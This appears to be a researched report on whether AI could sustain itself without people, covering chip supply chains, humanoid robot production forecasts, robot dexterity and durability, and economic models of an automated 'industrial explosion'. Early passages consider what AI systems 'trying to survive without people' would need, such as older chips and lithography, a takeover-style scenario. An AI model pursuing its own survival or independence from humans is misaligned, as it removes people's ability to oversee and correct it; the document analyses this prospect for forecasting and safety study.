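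Breakdowns in the chain have so far been less disastrous than the word "chokepoint" suggests. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which the lasers in older lithography machines need, until Russia's 2022 invasion shut down its two main producers. Chipmakers used their stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers. When Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine in 2024, the quartz mines reopened within weeks. In both cases, however, recovery depended on people to find substitutes or repair the damage. TSMC also sends experts to suppliers' factories to give hands-on training in quality control, which an automated chain would need some way to replace.

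AI systems trying to survive without people could rely on a shorter supply chain, since they wouldn't need the best chips. TSMC made NVIDIA's A100, which companies used to train many of the large language models of the early 2020s, without EUV machines. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but the AI systems wouldn't have to automate the production of ASML's EUV machines or Zeiss's EUV mirrors. They could also run on existing chips for some years while they tried to get production going. They would still need older lithography machines, photoresist and pure quartz, and a way to repair the equipment that makes them.

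## How fast could enough capable robots be built?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that if robots could do most manual jobs by the end of 2027, factories could probably be making a few million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps ten million. No robot can yet do most manual jobs, and researchers disagree about whether better software alone would be enough to change that.

### Production today

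*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
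| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the extrapolation that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months, which would bring it to roughly 75 million a year in 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers wanted their humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. A laboratory that buys two this year has no particular reason to buy four next year, whereas a warehouse that saved money with two might want fifty. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, since customers use those for inspection and security.

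Humanoid robot production kept growing quickly in 2026. AgiBot, the Chinese company with the largest share of the market, took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then three months to reach 10,000, according to eWeek's *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone*. It expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026)). But in April it expected to have only about 100 of its G2 factory robots on production lines by the autumn (CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026)). The American company Figure went from building one humanoid a day to one an hour in less than 120 days. Its robots go to its own researchers, to data collection and to teams developing commercial uses.

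### If demand surged

To estimate how much faster production could grow if robots suddenly became useful, Denain and Rivière looked at how wars changed factory output. The table gives each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's, before and after the surge in demand. The last column divides the second multiple by the first.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
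| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the fastest and slowest cases. They also assume that the doubling time for humanoid production lengthens to nine months, and that production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when demand surges. Three years of wartime growth would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year. Demand for a robot that could replace a worker might be much larger than demand for tanks, but wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products.

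Those figures don't include the time it takes to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint. In most Western countries it would take more than two years, although a company could convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months. American buyers may not benefit from China's speed, because the US government banned imports of new Chinese humanoid models in July 2026 (IIoT World, 2026).

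Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière expect these factories to need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, based on battery and car plants, but that may be too low. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, plans to employ 500 people in a factory of 70,000 square feet, and at that density the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but nobody has run one yet.

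The study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole build-out. It leaves out robots that build other robots and any speedup from superintelligent AI. Cotra expects AI to be far more capable than the study assumes by the time robots matter, so on her view the study's dates for a given surge in demand are probably too late.

### The gearbox problem

The robot part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Cameras, batteries and bearings wouldn't limit production, because the world already makes far more of them than robots would need.

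The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. These gearboxes suit joints that bear a lot of weight, such as those in the thighs. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière take as typical needs six, so the supply is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, a type common in elbows, and the world makes about 2 million of those a year, enough for the same number of robots. Because each robot needs both types, doubling the supply of just one wouldn't allow more robots to be built. The true limit today is lower than 500,000, because industrial robot arms and other machines use these gearboxes too.

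The cap is still about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, and it can rise. Reducers have to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but unlike chips they don't need a clean room, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding and accepting lower profits. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think supply could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Humanlike hands would make it harder to build that many, since a robot with many powered finger joints might need at least three times as many reducers.

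Allowing for both factories and reducers, they conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable after a surge at the end of 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

Todd (2025) is far more optimistic in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggesting that manufacturers could reach a billion humanoids a year within five years by converting car plants and other existing industry. Todd bases this on the amount of material the car industry already handles. But a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times as many as the world makes now, and car plants can't easily turn their steel into reducers.

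Lee thinks replacing people would take 100 million to a billion robots. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2033, ignoring robots that wore out. If production started at 3 million a year instead, it would take until about the middle of 2035. Manufacturing alone therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI by early 2036. But for that forecast to hold, a robot good enough to prompt this growth in production would have to arrive soon.

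### Bad brains or bad bodies?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their control software, which she thinks was also the main problem for driverless cars. If she is right, a software update could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either, and a software update can't fix hardware problems such as worn-out elbows.

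Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, takes Cotra's side more firmly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder argues that a crude hand can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have used other remote-controlled machines to build underwater and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Factories could also mount tools directly on robot arms instead of using tools made for hands.

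These examples show that good control can make up for many hardware limitations, but they are weaker evidence about cost and wear. Binder concedes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, and an operator handling plutonium will put up with a slow machine that needs constant maintenance. An amputee with a hook also still has a shoulder that will last for decades and can feel how hard the hook is pushing.

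Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have made Roomba vacuum cleaners and wheeled warehouse robots, thinks touch is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled with the matches and took about four times as long.

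Brooks also argues that robots lack training data on touch. Speech recognition and language models learned from recordings and text, which people already had good ways to store, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. In September 2025 he criticised Figure and Tesla for training robots on video of people's hands, because video doesn't capture how hard the fingers press. If he is right, robots' software is bad partly because their bodies can't collect the data it needs.

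The match experiment also gives Binder some support, since the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still do about as much in a week by working all 168 hours instead of 40. It could only do this if it hardly ever stopped for charging or repairs, so Lee's point about durability matters a great deal. A robot whose elbow motor failed every week wouldn't be worth buying, even if its software were very good. Lee describes a typical prototype as costing perhaps a million dollars, running for an hour or two on a charge and needing repair after a few days.

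People who build robot hands don't agree either. In Instrumental's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*, the roboticist Okamura wants smaller, cheaper and more accurate motors and sensors, and Goldberg doubts that humanoids will be ready within ten years. But Chinese manufacturers told China Electronics News (2026) that adding joints to a hand can make it fail more often, because the software has more to control.

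### How robots performed in 2026

The best evidence that software has been holding robots back comes from a test Figure published in September 2026. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not trained in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version trained the same way but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour finished only 9%, so better training data alone raised the success rate about sixfold. Still, the better version failed in 44% of trials, and towels and bedding don't need precise handling. A robot can fold a towel without a sense of touch, but would struggle to start a screw without one.

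Figure has also started using touch. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes software that uses touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms. The Decoder reported that the robot's fingertips can detect a force of three grams, and that it can take a single pill from a box and unscrew a bottle cap. This partly answers Brooks's criticism, though it also suggests that he was right about touch. A few demonstrations can't show how reliably the robot performs these tasks.

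Factory robots have much higher success rates, but on much narrower jobs. At a tablet factory in Nanchang, China, an AgiBot G2 loaded and unloaded testing machines for eight hours, completing 2,283 tasks without an error. But one shift is a short test. A robot that averaged one error every 760 tasks, or one every two hours and 40 minutes, would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect shift. In a later livestream from the factory, a G2 lost contact with a testing machine and two tablets were stacked together, so a person had to step in. Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* put the success rate after this fault at about 99.96%. At that rate, a robot would fail about once per shift.

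Robots are improving quickly at other factories too. Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts at its car factory for a full eight-hour shift, and their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, which still means one failure in every 50 attempts (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a garment robot that separates pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, but only for one type of fabric and one product. In the same report, a G2 making seat-belt parts finished a job in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker.

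A BMW manager in South Carolina told reporters in June that the company's humanoid robots were "still slower than humans" (The Star, *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories*, 2026). An earlier trial at the same plant suggests how much slower. In 2025, Figure's previous model loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours (Figure, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*). At three parts per cycle, it averaged about 150 seconds per cycle, while the job required 84. Some of the difference may be time the robot spent waiting for the line.

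Companies have published very little about how many hours a robot works between failures, the measure that matters most to Lee. Figure reported that the forearm failed more often than any other part, but not how often. Agility's humanoid, Digit, has worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, but Agility gives no count of breakdowns. AGIBOT reports more than 140 hours of cumulative continuous operation for the G2 at the tablet factory, while a company press release from July, AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026), gives more than 64. Both figures are less than a week, so they can't rule out the elbow that fails every week.

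Robot hands may be getting more durable. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* describes a human-sized hand with 16 powered joints that has completed more than 450,000 test cycles. At one grasp every 20 seconds, about the G2's pace, that would be 2,500 hours of work, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. But only 24,000 of the cycles included lifting a 5-kilogram weight, and at that pace those would take less than a week of continuous work. Honda also ran the tests itself, without the dust and knocks of a factory.

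The trials therefore support Cotra and Binder on what robots can learn to do, but leave Lee's doubts about durability mostly unresolved. Almost all the factory jobs were also chosen to suit the robot. IIoT World found that every humanoid in commercial use did one to three fixed, repetitive tasks. At one American parts factory, Digit carries baskets inside a plastic cage because no safety standard yet covers humanoids working beside people. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot in case it falls.

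### The last few per cent

Lee doubts that most employers will want a humanoid robot, even if someone builds a good one. He argues that for most tasks a simpler robot already does 90% of the job and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. It doesn't need legs, because someone can put the box of parts next to it. As these machines improve, he expects them to do 95 to 99% of the work while a person does the rest, and companies to expand by adding both machines and people.

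Carmakers' experience mostly supports this. At Hyundai's factory in Georgia, flat, wheeled robots slide under finished cars, lift them and move them. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Ben Armstrong, who studies industrial automation at MIT, told reporters that humanoids are "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" for basic jobs such as sorting parts.

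Binder replies that the remaining human tasks wouldn't hold production back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. At one task in 100, it could grow 100-fold. Binder expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

This is a better argument about growth than about self-sufficiency. It assumes that freed workers can go where the remaining tasks are, but a former warehouse worker in Ohio may not want to move to a mine in Chile. More importantly, if every person died, an AI production system that was 99% automated would stop at the first task that still needed a person. Lee could be wrong about how fast an automated economy would grow and still be right that AI will need people for decades.

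Lee therefore treats humanoids as an early warning. If robotics advances quickly but companies build few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If employers can use humanoids in more and more jobs, he thinks robots could be doing all the work after a decade or so. Poor hands wouldn't matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, since factories could fit their machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would also accept specialised robots as progress, provided they took over more of the stack. She wants to see a graph of how good robot hands are each year, and to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the problem would be cost, which usually falls with production, but otherwise Lee and Brooks would have a much stronger case.

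The number of humanoids is becoming harder to interpret. Brooks predicts that within 15 years people will use the word for machines with wheels instead of legs and simple grippers instead of hands, and AgiBot's G2 already has a wheeled base. AgiBot's planned shipments for 2026 look like the rapid rise that Lee said would change his mind, but he would learn little from robots in laboratories or showrooms. Orders from factories that have compared several models would be better evidence. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary compared several before choosing Digit, and it deployed seven in April 2026.

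## How fast would a fully automated economy grow?

If AI and robots could do all the work in the physical economy, its output could double about once a year, according to Binder's calculations from US government data. It now doubles every few decades. People who study this possibility call it an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth once automated factories can build more automated factories. The calculations don't predict when AI will be able to do all the work, or whether it ever will. Binder thinks current systems are not close, and writes that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

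### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, divide an industrial explosion into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. The stages are AI directing human workers, then robot factories that copy themselves, and finally nanotechnology, or machines that build things at the scale of atoms.

AI could start directing people before good robots exist. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Output doubles if the average worker becomes as productive as the best, triples if the average firm becomes as well run as the top firms, and doubles again if office workers move into manual jobs. Together, these gains multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong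 says this could happen within a few years.

The first two numbers are based on studies of workers and firms, but the doubling from office workers is a guess, and so is the assumption that AI could close the whole gap between average and top firms. Binder makes a much lower estimate in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series from 2026. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant better than 90% of its rivals gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. A third of 50% is about 17%, and replacing the factor of 3 with 1.17 cuts the total gain from 12-fold to under 5-fold, though the two sources may not measure productivity in the same way. Factories would also need far more equipment to make ten times as much, however good their workers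 became.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that robot factories could double in number about once a year. One compares what factories produce with what they own. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they owned. Davidson and Hadshar then guess that superhuman management might cut this time by a factor of two to four. The method's weakness is that much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, can't be used to build a factory.

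The other way is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. If it cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year, it would take five months. Having to build new factories for the robots, and to build them quickly, would lengthen this to one or two years, but free planning and management by AI might shorten it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less. They conclude in their appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so one year is near the fast end of their range. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

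They expect growth to speed up as factories gain experience and robots become cheaper. Judging by other industries, they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on, and the total could never exceed six years. A real economy would stop speeding up at some point, because there is a physical limit on how fast machines can copy themselves.

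### Nanotechnology and other small machines

Davidson and Hadshar guess at that limit by looking at animals. They suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This is their weakest estimate. Flies and rats show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have made, whereas a self-copying factory would have to start with rock and sunlight.

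A better argument that small machines would be fast comes from an engineer who commented on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The engineer pointed out that most industrial processes run about five times faster if everything in them is five times smaller. (Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions.) The engineer estimated that a workshop at one-fifth scale could copy itself in about five weeks. Once there were enough of these workshops, they could build full-sized machines.

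Energy may set a limit too. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make the next set, which takes today's panels about a year. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a solar power system made of thin plastic sheets that would last only a year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would take about ten days to collect the energy used to make it. After including the factories and shipping delays, Binder puts the shortest possible doubling time at between ten days and a month. But the sheets would need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder did not work out whether factories could make chips and robots that quickly.

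Cotra's alternative route to self-sufficient AI would skip the robot factories and use small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Cotra and Lee, Lee compares imitating the human body to building a bird. Aircraft outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building one that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Lee also thinks nobody knows how to manufacture parts that repair themselves as some living cells do.

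The speed of this route depends mostly on how long the research takes. Once the machines existed, they might multiply in weeks, but the comparison with flies and rats doesn't show how many years of experiments would come first. Forethought notes that the experiments for some technologies may require equipment that only an industrial explosion would provide. If that is true of these machines, Cotra's shortcut wouldn't save much time.

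### Binder's calculation

Binder avoids counting food as factory equipment by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's August 2026 article uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The technical version, in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of those industries and adds two, for robots and data centres.

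Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. Three matrices, or tables of numbers, describe what the industries need to produce it:

- *A* holds current inputs, the goods an industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel that goes into a car.
- *B* holds capital, the buildings and machines an industry must own per unit of yearly output.
- *D* holds replacement, the capital that wears out each year per unit of yearly output.

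If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, and people consume nothing, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

The economy uses up part of its output, replaces worn-out capital with another part, and adds the rest to its capital. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow, and only one mix of industries can sustain that rate.

A toy economy with two industries shows how this works. All the figures in it are invented.

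| To produce one unit a year | Energy used up | Machines used up | Machines owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Machines | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A tenth of the machines wear out each year. If *e* is the yearly output of energy and *m* is the yearly output of machines, then *e* = 0.1*e* + 0.2*m*, because industry uses all the energy. So *m* is 4.5 times *e*. An economy that makes 1 unit of energy a year also makes 4.5 machines, and to do so it must own 2 + (0.5 × 4.5) = 4.25 machines. Of the 4.5 new machines, production uses up 0.45 and another 0.425 replace worn-out ones, leaving 3.625 to add to the stock. The growth rate *g* is 3.625/4.25, or about 0.85 a year. The doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or about ten months.

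If new machines in the toy economy took six months to install, factories would have to make enough for an economy that had grown by a factor of *e*^(*g*/2) in the meantime (where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718). The equation would become *g* × *e*^(*g*/2) = 0.85, so the growth rate would fall to about 0.62 and the doubling time would rise to 13 months. If people instead consumed half of the surplus, *g* would halve and the doubling time would be nearly 20 months.

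The method assumes that doubling every input doubles output, because someone could build an identical copy of each factory, as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains. Today an extra factory would have no one to staff it, because nobody can copy the workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. Binder's automated economy would put everything into growth, with machinery rising from about 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

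### The cost of the workers

Robots would be a small part of this economy, because Binder expects them to pay for themselves in six weeks. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000, works all 8,760 hours of the year and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It would then do about $263,000 of work a year.

Each of these assumptions is generous. The price depends on factories making robots in the same numbers as cars, and working every hour of the year leaves no time for repairs, which are Lee's main worry about robots. The calculation also leaves out the cost of electricity and computing. A $100,000 robot working half the time would pay for itself in about nine months, which would still be an excellent investment but a much less extraordinary one. As robots became common, the wages of the workers they competed with would probably fall too.

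Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. But in Part 1, with factories running their present hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots cost ten times as much and need ten times as much computing. The computing estimate is also very uncertain. Part 1 assumes that a server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which plausible values span a factor of 10,000.

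### Delays, consumption and fuel

The table gives the doubling times from Part 1. Each row after the first changes only one assumption from the row above.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running their present hours | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing at their expected cost, present hours | 1.2 years |
| The same costs, but factories running around the clock | 0.9 years |
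| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes a month to start working, buildings six months | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

(The third row speeds growth up, since factories that never close get more out of the same machines.)

Part 1 finds that even if buildings took two years to become useful and equipment took six months, a fully automated economy would double in about a year and a half, before accounting for depletion or consumption.

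Consumption matters more. In the August article, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure appears to leave out delays and depletion, since the last row of the table includes them and gives a doubling time of 2.2 years for a similar level of reinvestment.

Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need more capital than gas plants. Binder's article puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one. Part 1 gives a growth rate of 0.45 a year for solar power with four hours of battery storage, which is a doubling time of about a year and a half. A reader commented on Part 1 that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

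The table makes a much smaller allowance for fuel than this, so its last row is probably too optimistic for an economy that avoids fossil fuels. If the solar economy consumed half its surplus, its growth rate would fall to about 0.22 and it would take three years to double, even with no construction delays. That is much slower than the headline figure, but it still means growth of about 26% a year.

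Binder also gives reasons why growth could be faster. All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and machines were relatively cheap. In Part 3, Binder lets industries drop their offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more workers and fewer machines. For example, a 1947 steel mill would suit an economy with plenty of robots better than a modern mill would. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months before accounting for consumption, though some of the changes rest on guesses about how far companies could simplify their equipment.

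The result isn't specific to the United States. Part 1 repeats the free-labour calculation with less detailed data for 18 rich countries and gets an average doubling time of 1.3 years, leaving out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

### The slow first years

Yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The United States has too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool factories for that mix. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how quickly the country could change if a planner directed all investment towards growth while keeping consumption at today's level.

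Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity output would grow much more slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. It would take 2.4 years to double if factories ran around the clock and construction had no delays, or four to five years with realistic delays and consumption. The second doubling would take only about two more years, because the economy would by then have most of the machinery it needed. Under the most pessimistic assumptions Binder tried, with 30% of output invested and a one-year delay for everything, the first doubling took nearly seven years.

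Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed up growth, because the factories that make machinery can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most of them are still in use and much of the rest is housing, which is little help in building a factory.

People might notice shortages before abundance. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder also thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

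The model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, again with factories running around the clock. If AI that could do all the work arrived in 2031, the model would reach 100 million robots between 2035 and 2039. Lee thinks replacing people would take at least that many. Self-sufficient AI by early 2036, as Cotra forecasts, therefore looks hard to achieve unless the AI production stack needs far fewer robots than Lee thinks or companies build many of them beforehand. In the model, automation also works in every industry from the start, and investors respond immediately. Binder accepts that a real transition might begin more slowly, but adds that companies may shift a lot of investment towards automation before AI can do everything.

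### If people still have to do some of the work

Binder's argument that output could grow 20-fold even if people still did one task in 20 depends on how many workers whose tasks are automated can do the remaining one. Suppose each task needs five of every 100 workers. Automating 19 of the 20 tasks frees 95 people. If they can all do the last task, it goes from five workers to 100, and output can grow 20-fold. If only one in ten of them can do it, the task has 14 or 15 workers and output can grow only about threefold.

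An economy that doubles every year would grow threefold in about 19 months and 20-fold in a little over four years. Engineers are much more likely to automate the last task within four years than within 19 months. AI giving instructions through an earpiece could let a larger share of people do the work, but it couldn't give them a surgeon's manual skill.

Many economists expect the tasks that people still do to limit growth for much longer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so that the "weak links" hold back total output. If *Yᵢ* is how much of task *i* gets done, total output is

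*Y* = *Z*(∫ *αᵢYᵢ*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) *di*)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

*Z* stands for general productivity, *αᵢ* for the importance of each task, and *σ* for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti take *σ* to be less than 1, which makes substitution difficult. For example, if *σ* were 0.5 and all tasks mattered equally, making nine-tenths of them infinitely productive would raise output only tenfold, unless people did more of the remaining tenth.

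Jones and Tonetti fit the model to decades of US data and then run it forward. Automation speeds up growth very slowly, eventually to at least 5% a year. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 19% higher by 2060. They expect these early results to change. They estimated how much of the economy was already automated by asking ChatGPT, and they describe this step as the main weakness in their work.

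Their model conflicts with Binder's less than these numbers suggest. Even an economy with weak links can grow a great deal once machines do most of the work, as the example with nine-tenths of tasks shows. Growth is slow partly because the model automates the remaining tasks at a pace that Jones and Tonetti base on the past. In a version where machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In another, people always keep a few tasks, and growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at them. Output is almost the same in both versions for the first 75 years, so we couldn't tell from growth figures in that period which of the two we were in.

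Binder starts with every task in physical production already automated, which is where the explosive version ends up. Part 1 argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics". The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known low estimates. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will get no better than it was in 2023.

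Economists also usually forecast GDP, whereas Binder forecasts physical output. GDP adds goods together at their prices, so if robots made steel almost free, a huge increase in steel might barely raise GDP. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". Haircuts and childcare could take up most spending while factories doubled their output every year, so slow GDP growth wouldn't prove Binder wrong. Physical output is the better measure of how many weapons or power stations a country can build.

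In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair comment, because the tables can show what would follow from full automation, but forecasts of when AI will be able to do all the work have to come from elsewhere.

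### Missing equipment

The input-output tables can miss shortages of particular machines. A commenter on Part 1 expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to yearly doubling because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for long delays by building more chip factories at once. But Binder acknowledged not having looked at this in detail, and said a bottleneck might go unnoticed within a larger industry.

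Part 3 partly addresses this by giving each industry its own construction delay, with extra time for chip factories to get running, and the growth rate hardly changes. But these delays assume that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and matches the fastest construction yet achieved. They also apply to whole industries, and the model treats all of an industry's output as interchangeable. A chip factory waiting for an ASML lithography machine can't use an ordinary machine tool instead.

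The commenter's objection is therefore stronger for the first few doublings than for the long run, when there would be time to build more suppliers. Another commenter suggested making older kinds of chips, but these use more electricity, which Binder expects to grow most slowly.

### Metals and oil

Metals would probably not slow growth much. Mining makes up only about 1% of the output of Binder's automated economy, so even large increases in its cost have little effect. Copper is the most important case. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. Part 1 estimates that in an economy ten times the size of today's, the ore would be about 0.15% copper and each tonne would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. That would lower the growth rate by less than 2%. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful, though aluminium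 motors and transformers are bulkier.

Some rarer metals could be harder to replace. Mining a tonne of dysprosium, which helps magnets in electric motors withstand heat, might take seven times as much capital in an economy ten times as large. A commenter on Part 1 calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate of production would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use much less of both metals long before costs rose that high, but electronics still need some gold.

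Oil is a more serious limit. The world has already extracted about half of what it can recover, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Beyond the first doubling or two, the slower growth rates for solar and nuclear power are therefore a better guide than the headline figure.

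One participant in a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that raw materials have never stopped growth before, so sceptics need to explain why they would stop it now. One possible reason is the speed of growth. Past doublings took decades, which gave people time to find new deposits and substitutes. Each doubling in Binder's economy would take about a year, although miners would also have far more machines and AI researchers.

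### Regulation and weak demand

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but thinks a permanent ban would be very hard to maintain, because some state or country would accept the robots and quickly become richer than its neighbours. Countries would also face military pressure to allow the robots, since a country whose output doubled every year would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival that started two years later.

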